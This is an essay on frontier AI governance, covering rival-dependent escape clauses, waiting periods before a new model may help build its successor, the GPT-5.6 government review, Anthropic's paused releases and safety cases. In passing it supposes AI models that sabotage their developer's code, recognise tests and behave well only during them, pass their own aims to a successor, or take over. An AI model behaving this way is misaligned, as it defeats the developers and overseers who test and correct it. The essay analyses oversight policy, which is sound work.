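Many AI developers' escape clauses depend on what their rivals do. In Karnofsky's account of the 2024 frameworks, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and Google DeepMind set thresholds but would choose suitable safeguards case by case. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a right to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework added a condition that made its adoption of some protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

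| Policy | Condition about other developers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe | If it loosens its own restrictions, consult government authorities and present the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | If it lowers its own safeguards, admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
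| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to the risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others don't adopt similar protections | No set procedure |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It is clearly ahead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are strong enough |

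Anthropic's 2023 clause comes closest to Lohmann's theory, because it applied only in a rare disaster. The 2024 clause could apply most of the time, because when several companies are a few months apart, one of them will often have weaker safeguards than the others.

The 2024 clause did at least give Anthropic a reason not to invoke it, since doing so would have meant admitting publicly that AI systems, including its own, were dangerous. OpenAI's conditions are stricter as written because the company has to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. But each developer decides for itself whether its conditions are met, often with little information about its rivals' internal models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to use its best judgment.

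The 2026 version also changes what happens when the evidence about rivals is unclear. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic kept its stronger safeguards unless it could point to a careless rival. Now it owes them only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, so when the evidence is unclear, it can go ahead without them.

Clauses like these can also reinforce each other. Suppose two developers would both keep strong safeguards if they were sure the other would, but each may relax them if it expects the other to. If each knows that the other has such a clause, both could relax their safeguards because they expect the other to, even though neither wants that outcome. An auditor with access to both companies could prevent this by confirming that neither had relaxed its safeguards.

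### What makes a promise bind

A binding promise needs a recognisable trigger, an outsider to check compliance, consequences for breaking it, and someone other than the promiser to enforce it. Anthropic's old promise to pause and its current promise to publish Risk Reports do well on different criteria.

| Condition | Promise to pause (version 2.2) | Promise to publish Risk Reports (version 3.4) |
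|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | No, because the capability thresholds were ambiguous | Yes, at least one report every six months |
| Outside check | Limited, because the company judged its own models | Anyone can see whether a report has appeared; outsiders review the contents in some cases |
| Cost of breach | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation, probably less |
| Outside enforcer | None with power to stop a release | The Trust can demand a review but not stop a release |

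AI developers can commit to outcomes, such as keeping catastrophic risk low, or to procedures, such as publishing a report. The public cares about outcomes, but nobody can measure catastrophic risk well, and it depends partly on what other companies do. A developer can therefore fail despite honest effort, or persuade itself that it has succeeded. Procedural commitments are easy to check and within the company's control, but the company can keep them perfectly while the danger grows. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside audit of whether the company followed its main procedures, and explicitly excludes substantive outcomes from that audit.

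A promise falls between the two if the developer agrees not to take a particular permission step until a named outsider has confirmed a stated fact. The developer controls whether it takes the step, and other people can see whether it waited. One such promise is the earlier example of a release that must wait until outside testers have failed to get past the safeguards. The test may still be a poor measure of safety, but the developer couldn't declare success on its own.

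Outside checks on Anthropic have become stronger. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. METR saw a private version of the August report and other internal data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's published review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Such reviewers can tell the public that a company has broken a commitment, but they cannot make it stop.

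California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic meets these requirements through a compliance document separate from its scaling policy, so the policy's goals don't necessarily become legal duties. Investors may also have some leverage, since American law lets them sue over a materially misleading prospectus. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate about having met its research threshold, but it doesn't oblige the company to respond in any particular way.

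Even a clear, well-audited promise is weak if the developer can change it without notice. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has committed to publishing each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could relax a requirement and release a model under the new rule on the same day.

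## Fixed timetables and waiting periods for frontier AI

Anthropic's old promise to pause depended on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and the company found that very hard to establish. A time-based rule avoids that question, because people who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree on how many days have passed. One proposal would put every developer on the same yearly timetable. Most of the others would make a developer wait before using a new model for a particular purpose, usually AI research.

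### One timetable for every company

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* sets out a yearly cycle. Before training a cutting-edge model, a company sends the regulator a plan describing how it expects the model to behave and what would make the company halt training. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of training runs, and the companies begin training. The regulator treats all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and tests them over the next six months. It may also let outsiders, including rival companies, look for unsafe behaviour.

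On 31 December the regulator approves for sale every model that behaved as expected and passed its tests. Safety researchers then have a year to study the approved models and design tests for the next size of model, which companies are already training. If no model passes, the next increase in size is delayed until one does.

The shared launch dates should remove the reward for rushing. Suppose one company skips safety work and finishes in February, while a careful rival takes until June. The first company could otherwise launch four months ahead, but under the timetable both launch on 31 December, so it gains no lead by skipping the work.

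Companies still have some reason to rush near the cut-off. The regulator takes late models in order of arrival, so a company that expects to finish on 7 July may miss the December launch unless it skips a week of checks. A company may also want a model early for its own use. The plan requires approval only for commercial use, and one commenter expected a company that made a sudden advance to exploit it internally without submitting the model.

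A single pass raises the limit for everyone, including companies whose own models failed. The plan also lets companies train models two or three generations old without oversight, so that a hostile regulator can delay a model but not ban it permanently. But a model that failed for a good reason doesn't become safe because two generations have passed.

The size of a training run is fairly easy to measure, but a company can also make a model more capable by finding better methods or by letting it reason longer before it answers. A limit on size might push companies towards sudden advances in method, which are harder to prepare for.

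The commenter who expected companies to exploit sudden advances internally also worried that, as systems approached superintelligence, the regulator would refuse every model because all of them would be at least somewhat dangerous. The plan tries to prevent an endless pause by requiring the regulator to keep to the schedule. But between 1995 and 2014, American agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress, over half of the total.

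### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower gains in AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His November essay developed this into a proposal for a law on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He describes uses ranging from routine jobs that AI companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a possible future model that builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

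Amodei proposes a waiting period that falls between these extremes. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable, according to the proposal as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei also wants federal AI law to be mainly a minimum standard that states may exceed in most areas, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A state might therefore be able to require a longer wait.

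Anthropic's 14-day wait, described earlier, could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wait is a voluntary experiment, so Anthropic can lengthen or drop it.

Anthropic's six-week delay separately postpones the training of a model, not the use of a finished one. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no specific incident prompted the decision. The delay is "at least" six weeks, so January is the earliest start.

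Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period with a more precise starting point. During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, known as checkpoints. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, for each checkpoint it wants to use. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. A legislature would first set the wait at 10 days and might later raise it to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together or one agent works for a long time. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

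Wang would let training continue during the wait. If the rule blocked training too, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. Their methods would also keep improving while training was paused, which could produce a larger jump in capability when it resumed.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes a much longer wait. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group expects this to delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own aims. Companies would probably also release models to the public before using them in research, which would give society more time to respond.

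Public release is a likely side effect of the AI Futures Project's rule. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require it by barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Patel's answer to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release is that a company that can't control a model well enough for public use shouldn't trust it to build the next one.

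The choice of starting point affects whether a company can use an unreleased model for research. In late November Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. Under Patel's rule, such a pause would also keep those models out of research on their successors, because their 90 days would not begin. Under Amodei's proposal, the company could hold a model back from the public and still use it for research once the wait was over.

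| Proposal | What starts the clock | What the developer may not do | Length | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Thresholds | 1 January | Train above the size limit, or sell a model before approval | A year for each size | The regulator postpones the next rise if no model passes |
| Amodei's proposed law | End of training | Use the model to improve future frontier models | 60–90 days at first | An agency can lengthen it |
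| Anthropic's experiment | End of training | Use the model to improve future models | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | Planned start in November | Begin pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Wang | Sending the hash to an auditor | Use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | The legislature; the auditor in emergencies |
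| AI Futures Project | End of training | Use the model in AI research | About nine months | The government |
| Patel | Public release | Use the model to build its successor | At least 90 days | Lawmakers |

### How a wait slows research

Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a company can continue its research during a waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

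A simplified example shows how much time the company loses. Suppose each new model takes 240 units of research. The company completes 1 unit a day with its old model, 2 with model 1, 4 with model 2, 8 with model 3 and 16 with model 4. It finishes model 1 on day 0.

| | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 60-day wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Day 120 | Day 150 | 30 days |
| Model 3 | Day 180 | Day 240 | 60 days |
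| Model 4 | Day 210 | Day 300 | 90 days |
| Model 5 | Day 225 | Day 330 | 105 days |

The first wait costs 30 days, half its length, because the company works at half speed for 60 days. As long as each model takes at least as long to build as the wait lasts,

days lost = wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model speeds up research by only 5 percent, a 60-day wait costs less than three days.

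The wait matters more as research gets faster. It increases the time needed to develop model 2 by a quarter and doubles the time for model 5. By then, models arrive so quickly that the newest is always still in its waiting period, and the company has to use model 3 to build model 5. Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod" in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits in that the wait slows development most when it would otherwise be fastest.

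The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept the rule, because they expect it to have little effect.

### Estimates of the delay

Published estimates of the delay use different milestones:

- **Full automation of AI research:** an AI system matches the best human researchers in the field and can do all of the work.
- **Automation of nearly all white-collar work:** AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
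- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
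| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

These figures are more consistent than they look. The milestones probably arrive in the order listed, and the delay grows with each new model, so later milestones are delayed more. With a 14-day wait, for example, the delay rises from two weeks to four and then to just over five. But all the estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

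Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, and calls this generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. If a company could use each small upgrade immediately, the model it used during a wait would be closer to the new one, and the delay would be shorter. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions.

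Changing one assumption in the underlying model can shift the forecast more than any of these waits. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI systems will quickly get better at "research taste", which includes judging which experiments are worth running. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) uses a similar model in which AI systems improve more slowly at one part of this skill, telling whether a good test result reflects something of real value. This moved the predicted date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month change that is four times the longest delay in the table.

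The effect of a wait also depends on how much AI contributes to research in the first place. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because Anthropic had good reason to give its more productive researchers more computing power, which also sped up the work. One formula that Tadepalli uses is

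progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

where labour includes work by AI, and progress is in proportion to the right-hand side. If returning to an older model halved the effective labour, progress would slow by about 32 percent, not 50.

Tadepalli concludes that this favours limits on computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid self-improvement by about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) judges such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, it prefers combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

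The estimate for the six-week delay is so small because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime, and can use what it has learned since November when pretraining starts in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. But slowing progress was only part of the purpose, and if the extra time prevents a theft of the model's weights, that benefit will be far greater than the benefit of a three-day slowdown.

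### Checking that nobody used the model

Anyone can check that a 60-day waiting period has passed, but it is much harder to check that nobody at the company used the model for research during it, because the company may be using the same computers to test one model, serve customers with another and run experiments with a third.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a simple delay to internal use requires verified records of how a company uses its computing power, because the company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored computers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a database in which each entry records the type of work, who ran it, the model and data used, and the hours of computing. An auditor could then check whether a model still in its waiting period had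 been used for research.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. A model that fixes an error in the company's payroll software clearly isn't doing AI research, but one that fixes an error in the training software may be. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

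A fixed wait is easier to verify than a claim that a model is safe, but harder to verify than a central bank's promise to hold interest rates until 2024. Under Patel's rule, outsiders could see when the wait began, but they would need an auditor to tell them whether the company had used the model before the wait ended.

### Equal treatment and time to test

A fixed waiting period treats all companies alike. The AI Futures Project says the same of limits on computing power, which a government couldn't easily use to punish a company it disliked. It thinks requiring each company to show that its risks are acceptable would be better if done well, but easier to abuse in this way. The agency in Amodei's proposal could also be used to punish a company if it could lengthen the wait for that company and not others.

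A wait also gives people time to test the model, though only Wang makes testing part of the rule. Even Wang's rule, in its basic form, doesn't require the model to achieve any particular result. If a test found on day 3 that a model was sabotaging its developer's code, the developer could still start using it when the wait ended. The earlier example of option value showed that such a delay can be worse than acting at once, because the developer loses time and then ignores what it learned. That example left out the benefit of slowing AI progress as a whole, which is Amodei's main reason for the wait and doesn't depend on any test.

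These two purposes may call for waiting periods of different lengths. Ten days might be enough for a standard set of safety tests, but a developer that wants to see how an agent behaves during a month-long project can't find out in 14 days. Patel's rule would add evidence from 90 days of public use, including problems the developer's testers hadn't thought to look for. But customers would mostly give the model their own work, which may reveal little about how it would behave if it were training its successor.

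### Safe models, dangerous models and relabelled ones

A fixed wait delays safe and dangerous models equally. Under Amodei's proposal, the harm to customers should be small because they could use a new model during the wait. The wait would mainly slow research, including any safety research that the rule doesn't exempt, and would matter least for models that barely speed research up. But how much a model speeds up research doesn't establish whether it is safe, and even one that helps little may have hidden aims.

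Developers could also avoid the wait by changing how they describe a model. Anthropic's pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier", which leaves the company to judge whether a new model does. A developer could instead split a large advance into small upgrades. Wang would prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. A developer that wrongly said a model was exempt would face a penalty.

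A waiting period that begins only when training ends also doesn't clearly cover earlier versions of the model. Developers often keep training a model in stages for months, and a version from halfway through may already be useful for research. Wang's rule covers such versions because it applies to every checkpoint and uses a hash to identify the exact weights.

The same precision could discourage repairs. If a developer found a safety fault on day 9 of a 10-day wait and retrained the model to remove it, the repaired version would have a new hash and start a new 10-day wait. A developer in a hurry might use the faulty version instead. Letting the original wait continue after small safety repairs would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide which changes were small.

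### Is 14 days too little?

Häggström calculates that Anthropic's 14-day waits might gain a total of 84 days (6 × 14). He assumes that the company will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress happens during the waits. He intends this to be generous to Anthropic, and it is, because research would continue with older models. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days accounts for this research.

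Even the longer wait is much shorter than Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock quote his September argument that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and conclude that his current proposals would not provide that extra time.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt a wait of 60 to 90 days unless competitors do too. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei's reluctance to act alone makes more sense if a less careful company would take the lead. But a waiting period delays a company by less than its full length. In the example above, a 14-day wait would delay each new model by about a week, so a developer with a three-month lead could probably accept a longer one.

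Lifland views the 14 days more favorably, calling the delay "non-negligible" and valuing the practice it would give. For example, Anthropic may learn how to keep one model out of research while hundreds of employees use others, which a regulator would need to know before requiring 60 days. Lifland still wants a longer period than Amodei proposes. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement.

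Nobody knows when extra time will be most useful, so there is reason to make the length of a waiting period adjustable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a complete pause is likely to come at the wrong moment, and that limits a government can tighten or loosen as it learns more would be better. Amodei's agency could lengthen the wait but not shorten it. To decide how much to lengthen it, the agency would need evidence about new models, much of it from the companies that had to wait.

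## Case-by-case approval and the quality of judgment

An agency that can lengthen the wait for one model but not for another is deciding case by case, even if every model first waits a fixed number of days. OpenAI made such decisions about its own models as early as 2019, and the US government began to take part in them in 2026.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only a small version, with 124 million weights instead of the full 1.5 billion. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

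OpenAI had no set test for taking these steps. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it based each release on what it had learned by then. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI's own detection program recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Withholding the full model would also have achieved less by then, because two graduate students at Brown University had rebuilt it with about $50,000 worth of computing and published their version in August.

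Although GPT-2 looks harmless in hindsight, delaying its full release did little damage, and OpenAI used the months to collect evidence. Without new evidence, there is no value in keeping a decision open. OpenAI could not take back weights once it had released them, so it started with weaker models to keep the early steps small.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

In early June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary 30-day window for reviewing frontier models. Developers could give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking skills. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

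Within three weeks, however, officials were deciding who could use a new model. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and would approve each customer itself. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

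OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it confirmed that it was delaying the full launch. The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026) adds that the authorities had received the first partners' details. Washenko wrote in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (2026), "So much for voluntary review." The order didn't require OpenAI to accept, but a company that will need the government's goodwill for years has good reason not to refuse.

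The restriction lasted about two weeks. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 would go on general release two days later, and it immediately began widening the preview worldwide (The News International, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff*, 2026). The Commerce Department had cleared the release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model to reach the public through a government access process.

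Officials were meanwhile writing a framework for later models. In late July, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that nobody outside knew how the review would work, which models would count as frontier models, or whether taking part was really voluntary. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them.

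The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the American law and national security publication Lawfare, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Conner could not establish which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. At the end of November Amodei was still asking for a law that would let the government block releases, which suggests that the review continued to depend on companies' consent.

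### Anthropic's paused releases

Anthropic's pause is a case-by-case decision that a developer made for itself. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had recently stopped general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

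The release pause has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic decides that the classifiers are good enough. Some news reports gave its length as six weeks, but that is the length of the separate delay to training.

The company seems to be using the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but a developer that expects them to punish any delay has some reason to reconsider.

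### A close fit, by an unknown standard

Each restriction addressed a particular danger. Officials worried about hacking, so they limited GPT-5.6 to customers they had checked, who could start using it while the review continued. Anthropic found problems with its classifiers and held back the releases that would have relied on them. A conditional schedule could have done the same only if its drafters had foreseen each problem. A fixed waiting period would have delayed both companies' models without requiring Anthropic to fix its classifiers.

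This freedom creates uncertainty for companies. The government has kept its whole standard secret, not just the test questions, so a company that plans to launch a model in the spring doesn't know which tests to run in the winter.

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the political left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers have a further disadvantage because they publish their models' weights and so can't offer officials a list of customers to approve one at a time. If the reviewers' usual remedy is a staged preview, these developers can only release the model or withhold it.

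Political pressure can make a reviewer stricter or more lenient. Johnson describes the November midterm elections as partly a voter backlash against AI, and House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Officials might therefore treat a model more harshly now than they would have in June. They might be more lenient with a company that has friends in the administration. GPT-5.6 may have won clearance in two weeks because its test results were good, because OpenAI lobbied well, or because officials wanted an American company to stay ahead. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applied because there is no published standard.

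### Do experts beat formulas?

The case for judgment also assumes that the people judging are good at it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s by comparing experts' predictions with a formula's predictions of the same thing, such as a diagnosis or whether a prisoner will reoffend. A formula here is any procedure that always produces the same prediction from the same information.

William Grove and four co-authors combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers analysed the data, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally good. Formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts, and the advantage was larger when the experts had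 information from interviews.

In practice, people often see a formula's answer and can overrule it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) studied this at 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after that stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer.

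Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often chose a yellow over an available green ended up with workers who left sooner. If these managers had overruled the test because they noticed something it missed, their hires should have been at least as good as everyone else's. The researchers conclude that many of these exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

These findings fit the evidence from Georgia, where the parole board did better than fixed release dates but relied heavily on a points system. A fixed date doesn't depend on a prisoner's risk, while the formulas in Grove's studies measure risk directly.

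### Rare and novel cases

Formulas do well because they weigh the same facts the same way every time and because researchers can set the weights from thousands of earlier cases with known outcomes. For the hiring test, they could use data on each worker who quit. No release of a frontier model has led to catastrophe, so nobody can fit a formula to such cases. Each new model also differs from the ones before it, so a formula based on last year's incidents may leave out the most important fact about this year's model.

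The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research, gave an example of such a fact. A formula might predict from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. A frontier model's reviewers may often find similar facts. For example, a model might behave perfectly in every test, but its records show that it had worked out which interactions were tests.

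However, an expert may judge poorly even when the formula is weak. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had spent years defending it, agreed that it can be trusted only when the expert works in an environment regular enough to learn from and has had long practice with feedback on earlier judgments. A reviewer of frontier models has little of either. Approving a model that later does no visible harm teaches the reviewer little, since the model may have been safe or the good outcome may have been luck.

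The hiring evidence therefore applies best to the routine parts of a permission decision. Checking thousands of customers for a restricted preview and deciding which user reports to investigate both resemble hiring, and a fixed scoring rule would probably do better than most reviewers at either task. Whether to let an agent run AI research unsupervised for the first time is a different kind of decision, and the studies don't establish who or what would make it best.

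How much skill an override requires also depends on its direction. In the earlier example, granting a permission brought a benefit of 10 if the system was safe and a loss of 20 if it wasn't. A reviewer who blocks systems that passed their test therefore prevents more loss than the benefit given up if more than one in three of those systems are unsafe. When a reviewer approves systems that failed, more than two in three must be safe for the approvals to be worthwhile, and the share must be higher still if the possible harm is greater. The poor record of the overruling managers is thus a much stronger argument against letting reviewers approve systems that fail than against letting them block systems that pass.

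### Decisions just before a deadline

Judgment can also suffer when a deadline is close. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has aimed to decide on applications by target dates, at first within 12 months for a standard application and 6 for an urgent one. The FDA can meet a target by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it.

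Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that after the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

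FDA staff disputed the data, and in July 2008 the journal published their objections along with a correction from Carpenter and colleagues. The corrected links were weaker, so the original ratios are too high to rely on, though the researchers stood by the general pattern. In 2012 Carpenter and three other co-authors again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Rushing may not explain all of this, because a drug with doubtful evidence may both take longer to review and turn out to be less safe. But their data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may also cut short the last stage of discussion.

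A deadline mostly affects hard cases, since reviewers finish the easy ones early. The 30-day window for frontier models is much shorter than any of the FDA's, and a reviewer who has no power to refuse is in a weaker position when it ends. If tests turn up something odd on day 25, the reviewer can only ask the company for more time. A company with a launch date to keep may say no, or the reviewer may decide that the odd result probably doesn't matter.

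### The dispute over safety cases

Requiring a developer to submit a written argument can discipline a reviewer's judgment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under safety-case-based pacing, a developer can expand the system's permissions only if outside assessors accept its safety case.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called a well-run version of this regime ideal. Several outside groups with an employee's level of access would each estimate how likely a company's work over a coming period was to cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, giving each group the same weight for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a limit. This fits Grove's findings fairly well, because people supply the estimates and a fixed formula combines them.

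The project's illustrative risk limit is 1 percent per company per month, chosen for an example in which racing ahead at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. With three companies, the total risk would reach about 40 percent in 17 months. The project calls this "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

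A limit on risk is attractive because it rewards anything that reduces risk, not just slowing down. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. A cap on computing power would leave that model running on fewer computers, but a risk limit would give the company a strong reason to withdraw it and find out what went wrong. The limit would also give the company and its rivals a reason to choose a safer design, even one that cost ten times as much to run. But the project warned that companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and that nobody could prove an assessor was biased.

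On 30 November the project's blog carried a much less favourable view. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives two main reasons and two lesser ones:

- **Deployment isn't the only danger.** A thief could steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model even if the company never released one. Waiting until a model is too dangerous to deploy is also like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge.
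- **Nobody knows how to make a convincing case.** For a model capable enough to be dangerous, researchers can't yet say even in theory what would prove it safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgment while under great pressure to let development continue, so companies would carry on as before with an official stamp of approval.
- **Favouritism.** Standards this vague would let a regulator treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.
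- **Excessive delay.** A pause might last so long that an adversary built powerful AI first, and people would wait longer for its benefits.

Westover supports the first objection with a thought experiment. Even a magic box that could predict whether any deployment would do direct harm wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't account for theft. A company that says it will stop once things become dangerous is also hard to believe, which is the problem of time inconsistency, while one that slows down now shows that it is serious. Stopping suddenly at the point of danger would also leave little time to negotiate with other countries.

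The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. In August the project already wanted the government to begin with simpler limits and add safety cases after more preparation. Westover's magic box judges one deployment at a time, whereas the August proposal would assess a company's whole operation, which could in principle include its security. Both face the objection that assessors can't yet do the work. Westover's ideal is pure judgment, with a competent team deciding at every moment how much AI research is wise. Westover rejects it only because nobody could agree on such a team or write it into law.

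For now, Westover prefers blunt rules. Companies might have to wait six months before using a model for AI research, or limit the computing power for that research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

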